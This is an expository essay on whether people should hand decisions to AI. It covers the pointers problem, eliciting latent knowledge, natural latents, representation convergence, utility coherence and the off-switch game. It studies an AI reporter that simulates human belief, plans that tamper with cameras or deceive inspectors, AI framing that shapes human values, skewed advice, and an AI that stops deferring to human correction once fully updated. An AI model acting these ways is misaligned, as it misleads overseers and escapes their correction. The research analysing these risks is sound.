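The choice matters most in borderline cases. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so an AI that wants diamonds has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who think only of whole human minds may never have to answer that, but once they describe minds in terms of brain regions and abilities, any new definition of "person" either includes chimpanzees or leaves them out. An AI that translated the word for itself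 would be deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

### Values that concern hidden things

A human can at least check whether a house is dry, but Wentworth (2020) emphasises in *The Pointers Problem* that people cannot directly observe many of the things they value. He represents a person as an agent with a network of causes and effects. Most of the variables in it are latent, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them. Other people's happiness is latent, and so is the exact position of every atom in a tree. People care about the real values of these variables, not about their own estimates. Someone who wants a missing friend to be living happily would not get what they want from an AI that merely convinced them that the friend was happy.

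But a latent variable is part of the person's model, and the world may contain nothing that matches it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI can't make the ghosts happy if there are none. It also can't help by convincing the person that the ghosts are happy, because the person doesn't just want to believe it.

If the AI uses the human's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the variables that the human's utility function takes as inputs. *The Pointers Problem* is named after the question of what, if anything, those variables point to in the world or in another agent's model.

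Suppose that a dry night at home is worth 100 units to the human, and that 20 of those come from keeping their grandmother's ghost company. The AI's model contains no ghosts. If the AI drops those 20 units, a dry night at home is worth 80, the same as evacuating, so it will tell the human to leave whenever there is any chance of a flood. But if the human would say on reflection that what they valued was remembering their grandmother in her own house, the dry night should still be worth 100, and the AI should act as it did before. The AI can't work out which value is right just from knowing that there are no ghosts.

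In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) treats goals like this as a separate problem. His example is an AI that has to find the sister of someone who has no sister. He argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems, including changes in the level of detail and changes in context, and that they need different solutions. For example, a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another, and a more detailed model of the finger wouldn't reveal the difference.

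Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't solve the pointers problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a distant country. People will rank a world low if they notice a picture of mass graves, but they often won't see one. The AI may then conclude that people prefer a genocide that stays out of the news to one that is reported.

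The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. But people would have to predict the results with their own models, which may be wrong or unable to represent the action. For example, someone who lived before modern science couldn't have ranked a plan to edit genes.

Some latent variables clearly match patterns in the world. Looking at one tree tells an observer about other trees, so an AI or an alien with very different concepts could still discover the pattern. How many human concepts are like "tree" is partly an empirical question. Even when the AI has the right concept, the human needs a way to make the AI use it when evaluating a plan.

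### The diamond vault

Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the latest video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best.

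The video looks equally good whether a sequence of actions stops a thief, replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens. But if the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because someone will tamper with it, its calculations must represent the tampering in some form. If people could get at this information, they could reject the plan.

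Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they're sure of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's picture of the world into the human's. For example, the human may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and works out which of the human's descriptions fits. Another, the human simulator, uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

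In every training case, the person's belief is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the people labeling the cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it repeats their mistakes.

The difference could matter a lot in the flood example. Suppose the AI has exactly the human's utilities, and the human's camera shows the house but not the neighbour's farm. There was no gate in training, so the house and the farm were always both dry or both flooded.

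| Night | House | Farm | Direct translator: is the farm dry? | Human simulator: is the farm dry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low river (in training) | Dry | Dry | Yes | Yes |
| Flood (in training) | Flooded | Flooded | No | No |
| AI opens the gate (new) | Dry | Flooded | No | Yes |

Suppose also that the human wouldn't realise from the AI's commands to the gate where the water will go. With the direct translator, the AI correctly values opening the gate at 30 and leaves it shut, so letting the AI decide is still worth 92 to the human. With the human simulator, it values opening the gate at 100 and opens it every night, so letting it decide is worth only 30. The AI in the earlier example opened the gate because it overvalued a flooded farm. This one values a flooded farm correctly and models the river accurately, but it combines the two wrongly.

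### Can better training data pick out the translator?

Christiano and colleagues look for training data on which the two reporters would give different answers. They could ask someone to tamper with the vault in a way that would fool an observer, and then to label the case truthfully. This would rule out a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that works out everything a person could conclude after considering every trick a person might think of. That reporter would still be wrong about tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

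AI assistants could help people understand more, so that they could label harder cases. But learning things in a form people can follow may take far more computing power than training a network to predict. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does, as well as predict the shapes of proteins. It could take much more computing power to train than a system that only predicts the shapes.

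The last proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's own model of the world that would give the best predictions. The best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could then predict the video perfectly but could not answer the question about the diamond.

None of this shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that will still work for much more capable systems. They say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. They also think people might quickly recognise the right translation once they saw it, even if they could never have discovered the AI's model themselves.

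The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later held a contest for solutions. One idea in the center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, such as one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by changing its answers based on some irrelevant detail of the predictor's calculations.

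For many ordinary decisions, people can check what happened. If, the morning after the AI opened the gate, the human walked to the farm and added what they saw to the training data, the human simulator would start to lose points. Christiano and colleagues agree that extra sensors and inspections are sensible, but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might find plans that deceive the inspectors too. The AI's forecasts of whether the house will flood are safer to use than its answers about things nobody will ever check.

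More recent mathematical work clarifies what a translation would achieve, but doesn't supply one. The main theorem behind Lang and Forré's 2025 method takes the features people care about as given, and Nayebi's 2026 bounds on communication assume shared states. Both results therefore apply only after someone has found a translation.

### Outcomes nobody had thought of

Translating the AI's description into the human's terms also requires the human to have a term for what might happen. Philosophers and economists call it "awareness growth" when someone starts to consider a possibility that had never occurred to them. It differs from ordinary learning because the person has no earlier probability to update.

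In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, for updating probabilities when someone learns of a new possibility. The old possibilities become less likely, but their probabilities stay in the same ratio. Suppose the human gives a dry night a probability of 0.9 and a river flood 0.1. The AI then mentions an old dam upstream that the human has never heard of, with a 0.1 chance of bursting tonight. Under the rule, a dry night is still nine times as likely as a river flood, so their probabilities become 0.81 and 0.09.

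*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) extends the result to discoveries that rule out a state the person had considered possible. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson criticised the rule in 2021. A general difficulty for the rule is that the new possibility may affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For instance, when the human hears about the dam, they may realise that it holds back most of the water that would otherwise cause a river flood. They could then reasonably consider a river flood much less likely relative to a dry night.

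Let u be the utility of being at home when the dam bursts, and suppose that evacuating is still worth 80.

| | Dry | River flood | Dam bursts | Expected utility of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing of the dam | 0.9 | 0.1 | Not considered | 90 |
| Under reverse Bayesianism | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 81 + 0.1u |
| If the dam also prevents river floods | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 88 + 0.1u |

If u is −50, staying has an expected utility of 76 under reverse Bayesianism and 83 if the dam also prevents river floods, so the human's choice depends on how they revise their probabilities. A human who trusts the AI's forecasts can skip this question and adopt the AI's probabilities for all three events.

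They can't get u in the same way, because neither the old utilities of 100, 0 and 80 nor the human's past choices determine it. Two people could have agreed on every earlier decision and still disagree about the dam, because one sets u at −50 and the other at −1,000. With the probabilities in the last row, the first person should stay and the second should leave.

The AI could try to predict what value the human would give after thinking about it. But someone with no settled opinion may give a much lower value if the AI describes people drowning in their beds than if it describes the cost of rebuilding the house. An AI that chooses the description can therefore influence the utility it is trying to learn.

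## Do humans and AI systems divide up the world alike?

The dam was new to the human, but people have long had words for rain, houses and harm, and an AI trained on human writing may have learned the same concepts. There is also a theoretical reason to expect different minds to share some concepts even if neither learned from the other. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one mind's concept must have a counterpart in another's. They point out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, so babies must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to.

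### Natural latents

The theory concerns two agents who each try to explain how two observable things are related. Each uses its own latent variable, which it infers rather than observes. Suppose the observable things are the kitchen and the front room on the morning after a storm, and the human's latent variable is whether the river flooded the house overnight.

This variable meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once you know the latent variable, you learn nothing more about one room by looking at the other. If the human already knows that the river came in, finding mud under the sink is no further evidence about the front room. The second, redundancy, is that you can work out the latent variable from either room alone. The human can tell from the floor of either room whether the river came in.

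In symbols, let X₁ and X₂ be the two observable things and Λ the latent variable. Mediation and redundancy then require

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ) and Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are functions that read off the value of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Any small region of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the particles in one region tell you almost nothing about those in a distant one.

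Suppose the AI explains the state of the two rooms with its own latent variable, such as a long list of flow rates, and this variable also satisfies mediation. By the theorem, the AI's variable must then determine whether the river came in. To see why, suppose that some value of the variable left this uncertain, with a flood probability of 0.5. The two rooms are independent given that value, so there would be a 0.25 chance of a wet kitchen and a dry front room. But this can't happen, because the river always wets both rooms or neither.

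The converse of the theorem also holds. Among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents are certain to have a counterpart whichever latent variable the AI uses. The AI could use the state of the kitchen, because someone who already knows that state can't learn any more about the kitchen from the front room. It could equally use the state of the front room. A human concept that is certain to have a counterpart in either case must therefore be possible to work out from either room alone, as a natural latent is.

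Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents give the same probabilities to the observable things, which seems to rule out an AI with better probabilities than the human. The argument about the two rooms doesn't need this assumption, because it used only the AI's own probabilities. The human and the AI can disagree about how likely the river is to come in, as long as the AI, like the human, is certain that the river will wet both rooms or neither.

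### A coin with an unknown bias

Real cases rarely meet the conditions exactly, since a burst pipe can wet the kitchen alone. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure how far a case falls short in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Let ε_red be the uncertainty that remains about a variable after seeing either observable thing alone, and let ε_med measure how far the two things are from being independent given another agent's latent variable. Someone who knows that agent's variable is then uncertain about the first variable by at most

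ε_med + 2ε_red.

In their example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether most were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches have the same majority about 98% of the time, because they are likely to differ only if the coin is almost fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first.

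The tosses are independent once we know the coin's bias, so ε_med is zero. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. The same limit applies to any other variable that makes the two batches independent, so a physicist who described the coin by its shape and weight could also work out Carol's "mostly heads" almost every time.

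This guarantee depends on having plenty of evidence. With a single toss in each batch, ε_red is 0.92 bits and the limit is 1.84 bits, which rules nothing out because uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1 bit.

### Concepts without a guarantee

Many human concepts may not be natural latents. Consent, for example, often leaves few traces, each of them ambiguous. Suppose a farmer signs a form that lets the human flood his field. He might have signed it willingly or because someone threatened him, and he might keep quiet afterwards in either case, so neither the form nor his silence shows whether he consented. An AI could therefore predict both perfectly without a variable for consent. It might still have one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

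A natural latent can also stop being one when circumstances change. Before anyone built the gate, the house and the neighbour's farm were always both dry or both flooded. "The valley flooded" was then a natural latent over the two, and any AI that explained how they were related had a variable that determined whether the valley had flooded. The gate can flood the farm alone, so the two no longer always match. The human now needs separate variables for the house and the farm, but the theorem never guaranteed that the AI would have them.

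Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Do neural networks converge?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and treats inputs with similar lists as alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, they suggested that networks move towards one ideal representation of the world's statistical structure as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence was that different networks increasingly placed the same items close together.

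One way to measure how similarly two networks group things starts with, say, 1,000 pictures and their captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that an image network places nearest to it. They then find the ten captions that a language model places nearest to that picture's caption, and count how many of them belong to the ten pictures. If the two networks had nothing in common, about 1% would match by chance.

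Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can look more alike even when they are unrelated. On measures that compare the whole arrangement of items instead of just the nearest neighbours, the score expected by chance grows with the length of the lists of numbers the networks use to represent items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Going from 12 layers per network to 48 raises the number of comparisons from 144 to 2,304, so the best match will be higher by chance alone.

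To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity well above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still had the same items as neighbours, but not the same distances between them.

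Researchers still disagree about what this means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between local and global results hard to interpret. In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match over many layers can itself remove the global convergence. They consider global convergence an open question.

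If a human and an AI agreed about which houses are most alike, it would help the human explain "dry" to the AI. After a few examples of dry houses, both would probably group the same ordinary houses with them. But a utility function also depends on where a concept ends. Both could agree that seepage in the cellar is more like a burst pipe than like a river flood, and still disagree about whether seepage counts as a flood. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity between representations doesn't establish what they are about. If two networks both group dry houses with houses that merely look dry on camera, their agreement doesn't mean that either represents dryness.

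### Judgements of similarity

Two networks could also agree and still group things in ways that people wouldn't. To compare networks with people, psychologists use a task in which someone picks the odd one out of three objects. The third object changes which features of the other two matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the main collection now has 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects.

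In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected as many judgements from two AI systems. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures of the objects and ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of them. From each set of choices, the researchers scored every object on 66 dimensions, such as how closely it relates to animals or food. They then used these scores to predict choices they had held back and to sort objects into 18 categories.

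| | People | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back choices predicted correctly (chance 33%) | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Highest accuracy possible, given how consistent the choices were | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Objects sorted into the right category (chance about 10%) | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |

Each column predicts a system's choices from its own earlier ones, so the predictions show that each system's choices follow a pattern, but not that the patterns are the same. Direct comparisons show partial agreement. Du and colleagues compared human similarity scores for 48 of the objects with those of two other models. The correlation was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which can process images, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which handles only text. In the conference study *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people picked the same odd one out in 47% of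 cases, compared with 33% by chance.

Du and colleagues found that people and both AI systems used dimensions related to animals, food, technology and transport. People relied on colours and shapes, such as "red" and "tubular", more than the AI systems did. The AI systems had some narrower categories of their own, such as headwear and frozen treats.

People and networks can also make the same choice for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied 20 million odd-one-out choices by VGG-16, an older network that classifies images. People mostly grouped objects by what they are or what they are for, while the network relied much more on how they look. Four other image networks showed the same tendency. The network might group a tomato with an apple because both are round and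 red, while a person groups them because both are food. If a red ball replaced the apple, their choices would differ.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words, not only names of objects. The models rated qualities such as how arousing the word is, or how much people experience the thing by smell. For each model and quality, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings were less like a person's than another person's would be. They found no evidence of such a gap in 16 of 28 comparisons for qualities not directly tied to the body, such as emotion, in 4 of 24 for the senses, and in 2 of 20 for bodily movement.

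The results for emotion are encouraging, since emotions matter for welfare. But the models rated arousal in response to a prompt about how arousing "human beings think each word is". A good answer shows that a model can predict what people would say, but not that it would use the same concept to choose a plan. The human simulator in the vault problem was dangerous because of that difference. These models are several years old, and newer ones may match people better.

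### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess lets researchers study an AI that knows more than people do. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its internal numbers. This fits the idea that different minds working on the same problem tend to find the same concepts.

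Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They defined a concept as a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger throughout the chosen line than in the worse ones. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't already know it but could learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't express them better than human games did.

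Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
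| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke one of Black's pawns to advance, planning to retreat the bishop to that same square later. Once the pawn has advanced, White can safely give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that otherwise loses. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with others based on the same concept.

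The study was small and had no comparison group that studied other puzzles. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this possible but less likely with such experienced players, and call the result a proof of concept.

The AlphaZero experiment suggests that people can sometimes learn an AI's concept even when nobody can put it into words. But it covered only concepts that another AI could learn, and the people who learned them were among the best chess players in the world. Chess players and AlphaZero also use the same definition of winning, so players can test an unfamiliar idea by seeing whether it wins games. There is no equivalent test for an unfamiliar idea about what makes someone's life go well.

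### From everyday objects to harm and consent

Agreement about tomatoes and headwear is weak evidence of agreement about harm, consent or welfare. The odd-one-out task tests judgments about which things are most alike, but moral decisions often depend on whether a borderline case counts as harm or consent. A sedated patient who nods is more like someone who agrees to an operation than someone who refuses. Two people can accept this and still disagree about whether the nod is consent.

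A small disagreement about such cases also matters more when an AI searches for the best plan. Suppose the AI has a hundred plans that would keep the house dry. Ninety-nine of them are worth 90 to both the human and the AI. The other floods the farm while the farmer is away. The human values it at 30, but the AI doesn't count the flood as harm and values the plan at 98. If someone picked a plan at random, the disagreement would lower the human's expected utility by only 0.6. But the AI picks the plan it values most, so the human loses 60. An experiment on a random sample of plans would show 99% agreement between the two.

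### Does the AI have consistent preferences?

Even if the human and the AI share concepts, the AI may not have a single utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether one utility function could explain their choices. They reported that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

To fit a utility function to a model's choices, researchers give each outcome a utility and assume that the larger the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the outcome with the higher one. The sizes of these gaps therefore depend on how consistently the model chooses, and may not match the risks it would accept. Mazeika and colleagues recognise this difference, and their research programme includes testing whether models' utilities have the expected utility property.

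A later study, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), asked open-weight models to compare populations, half-lives, jokes and people in moral dilemmas. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings, to control for the effects of presentation. Several underlying rankings predicted the models' choices better than a single one did.

This difference could matter in the river example. Suppose an AI values evacuating at 90 when the question mentions safety and at 60 when it mentions inconvenience, and each wording is used half the time. If the AI always valued evacuating at the average, 75, letting it decide would be worth 92 to the human, as before. The inconsistent AI chooses staying home on half of the nights when its flood probability is 0.3, so letting it decide is worth only 91.

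A model's answers may also be a poor guide to what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 utility rankings, each for one model and one kind of outcome, and each ranking predicted more than 85% of the choices not used to fit it. The researchers then asked the models to produce work for a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. If the rankings described what the models were trying to achieve, the models should have done better work for outcomes they ranked highly, but the paper reports a gap between utilities and behaviour.

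*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies which real tasks models choose, rather than which tasks they say they prefer. It cites a study by Zhou and Ackerman that also found no reliable way to improve models' work by appealing to their preferences, and another that found that the preferences models reveal in their choices are only moderately coherent.

A model that works equally hard for every outcome could still be a good agent for the human, because the human wants it to pursue the human's goals, not its own. But its answers to a questionnaire would then be weak evidence of how it makes decisions delegated to it. For a single decision, such as whether to evacuate, the human only needs the AI to choose consistently in that decision, which a tester can check by varying the wording and the stakes. The argument for deferring on every decision requires a consistent utility function over far more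 outcomes than anyone has tested.

### Ordinary decisions and unfamiliar ones

An optimist could argue that human and AI concepts already match closely enough for ordinary decisions. People and AI systems agree on many everyday categories, and an AI trained on human writing has seen many examples of what people call a flood. A wet floor is also easy to detect. When the stakes are modest, small differences in meaning do little harm.

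A pessimist can reply that people and AI systems are most likely to disagree where the AI knows more than people do. AlphaZero's best moves went against principles that grandmasters rely on, and the studies of similarity tested only things that people already understand. People would benefit most from the AI's knowledge in the same cases where they can't check its concepts.

Both can be right, because an AI can be better informed in different ways. If the flood AI forecasts better only because it has a longer record of river levels, it probably means the same thing by "flooded" as the human does. But if it forecasts better because it has found a pattern that nobody can name, the human has much less reason to assume that the AI would agree with them about who counts as displaced or harmed in an unprecedented situation.

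## What can a human do short of handing over every decision?

A human who doubts that the AI shares their values can still use its forecasts. An AI that valued evacuating at 96 would evacuate every night if it made the decision. But if it reported its probabilities honestly, the human could combine them with their own utilities and still get the full 92 from the original flood example.

### Asking for advice

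Advice can be better than delegation even when the adviser has the right utilities. Suppose a weather forecaster called Alice always gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. A listener thinks Alice forecasts much better than they do but is slightly overconfident, so if she said 75%, they would set their own probability at only 70%.

| Alice's probability of rain | Chance that she reports it | Listener's probability after hearing it |
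|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 35% |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0% |

Before hearing from Alice, the listener gives rain a probability of 40%, the weighted average of the last column. Suppose a ticket costs 72 and pays 100 if it rains. A listener deciding alone refuses it and gets 0. Alice would buy it whenever her probability was 75% or 100%. This happens 30% of the time, and it rains in three quarters of those cases, so letting her decide has an expected gain of 0.3 × (75 − 72) = 0.9. A listener who hears her forecast and then decides will buy only when she says 100%, for an expected gain of 0.05 × 28 = 1.4.

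Deciding after hearing Alice's report is therefore better than delegating to her, and delegating is better than deciding alone. Some options tie at other prices, but the order never reverses. By Good's theorem, hearing the report can't lower the listener's expected utility, because they can still do whatever Alice would have done.

This advantage depends on the listener using the report well. If the ticket cost 50 and Alice said 75%, both she and a listener who interpreted her correctly would buy it. A listener who dismissed her forecast and refused to buy would lose 5 units of expected gain. Advice also takes time, and an AI may skew its report to bring about a particular decision, which can make asking it worse than letting it choose.

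### Trust on one topic

The listener would let Alice decide about a ticket at any price, although they would never adopt her 75%, because they trust her only about rain. Total Trust, proposed by Dorst and colleagues, can apply to just a few chosen quantities. If the listener learns that Alice's probability of rain is at least 75%, they move to exactly 75%, because the days when she says 100% offset her overconfidence on the others. If they learn that it is at most 25%, they move to exactly 25%.

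If Alice is certain of her own probabilities, someone who totally trusted her about everything would have to adopt those probabilities exactly. Trusting her only about rain doesn't require this, but it covers only decisions that depend on rain alone. It doesn't cover buying a ticket that the seller refunds unless Alice gives a particular forecast.

Most real expertise is limited to certain topics. A weather service is a good guide to tomorrow's rain but not to share prices in ten years. Yet ordinary decisions often involve several topics. Whether to evacuate depends on whether the river will flood, whether the council will let people return, and how much the human would mind moving. An AI that makes the decision settles all three questions. If the human asks it only for the probability of a flood, they can use their own judgement on the other two.

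### Should the AI's verdict replace the human's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what to do with your own reasons once you have heard from an authority. Preemptionists such as Linda Zagzebski hold that the authority's verdict should replace your reasons. Defenders of the total evidence view hold that you should weigh the verdict together with everything else you know. Lange defends a version of the total evidence view for AI.

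The main case for preemption is the track-record argument, which goes back to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the human is right about 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. A human who always follows the AI gets 90 right, while one who gives their own reasons enough weight to overrule it in a random half of the disagreements gets only 80.

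But people sometimes do know which half to choose. Suppose the human has seen something the AI hasn't in five of the disagreements, and is right about four of them. Overruling the AI in only those five raises the total to 93. So the argument applies to people who overrule an authority because they feel sure, but not to people who have evidence the authority lacks.

To use such evidence correctly, the human must know what evidence the AI's forecast already includes. Suppose the AI reports a flood probability of 0.12, and the human has seen water seeping through the embankment. Given the AI's evidence, seepage is twice as likely on a night when the river floods as on a night when it doesn't. The human should then move to about 0.21, which is just high enough to justify leaving home. But if the AI's sensors had already detected the seepage, this update would count it twice, and the human should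 stay. The safest course is to tell the AI about the seepage and ask for a new forecast.

Lange worries that people will skip this step. Because an AI has a good record and nobody can follow its reasoning, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. They may also lose the ability to notice its errors, since it shows none of the hesitation that might reveal an unsure human expert. He proposes that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

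- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI has plausibly not considered.

In every other situation the user defers, so this view is closer to preemption than its name suggests. A preemptionist could accept the first two exceptions by denying that the AI is an authority on the question in those cases. The two views disagree mainly about whether the content of a verdict can count against it. A standard example is a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The patient's only reason to doubt the doctor is the advice itself. But if they had put the chance that the doctor was unreliable at 1 in 100, and the chance that anyone should take so many pills at 1 in a million,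 they should change their mind about the doctor.

Someone who reasons with probabilities doesn't need a general rule for choosing between the two views. Alice's listener works out how likely rain is, given that she said 75% and given everything else they know, rather than automatically replacing their 40% with her 75% or averaging the two. If they had no evidence of their own and no reason to think her overconfident, they would arrive at 75%, as preemptionists recommend.

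Lange argues that keeping people involved also preserves their skills and gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. He thinks few current AI systems easily meet the standard for deference, though some medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing.

All these ways of using advice require the AI and the human to share an ontology, but not a utility function. A forecast that the river's discharge will pass some level doesn't help a human who can't tell what that means for the house. A probability of "evacuation going well" is misleading if the AI counts displaced families as safe and the human doesn't. The human simulator in the vault problem would also give misleading advice. Asking for advice therefore avoids the argument's second premise, about utilities, but still relies on its third, about states and outcomes.

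### The off-switch game

The AI could also defer to the human about values. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as the off-switch game, in which an AI tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. The AI can act at once, do nothing, or propose the act and let the human approve or reject it, where rejecting it amounts to switching the AI off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for a traveller. It thinks the booking's value to the traveller could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the traveller has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings they approve are worth 30 on average. Asking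 is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

This is Good's theorem again, with the AI now gaining by learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always approves good acts and rejects bad ones, asking the human never lowers the AI's expected utility, and raises it whenever the AI thinks the act could be good or bad.

People make mistakes, so an AI also has to consider how often the human's answer will be wrong. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of asking for any pattern of mistakes by treating a fallible human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function. If the AI would otherwise act at once, their calculation implies that asking is worth

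(chance that the human rejects a bad act × average loss avoided) − (chance that the human rejects a good act × average gain missed)

more than acting. In the hotel example, a traveller who never makes mistakes has a 40% chance of rejecting a bad booking, which avoids an average loss of 20. The difference is 8, as before.

| What the assistant thinks the booking is worth | Booking at once | Asking a traveller who makes no mistakes | Rate of mistakes above which asking is worse |
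|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An assistant that is 90% sure the traveller will like the hotel still gains by asking, but only by 0.5. It should book without asking if it thinks the traveller's answer will be wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth points out that answers can be wrong for many reasons. The AI may mishear, and people sometimes lie or deceive themselves about what they want.

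An AI can value the human's answer and still refuse to be bound by it. If 2% of the traveller's answers are wrong, having to follow the answer is worth slightly less than 40 to the assistant, while hearing it and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever the traveller said.

The formula also shows that an AI loses nothing by asking a human who approves every proposal. For example, a human who watches only the camera on the house might approve opening the gate every time the AI proposes it, and the neighbour's farm would still flood even though the AI deferred every night.

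### When the AI has nothing left to learn

The last row of the table shows the problem of fully updated deference. An AI defers in this game because it expects to learn something about what the human wants. Once it thinks it has learned all it can, it has no reason to ask, and it has a reason not to ask if the human ever makes mistakes.

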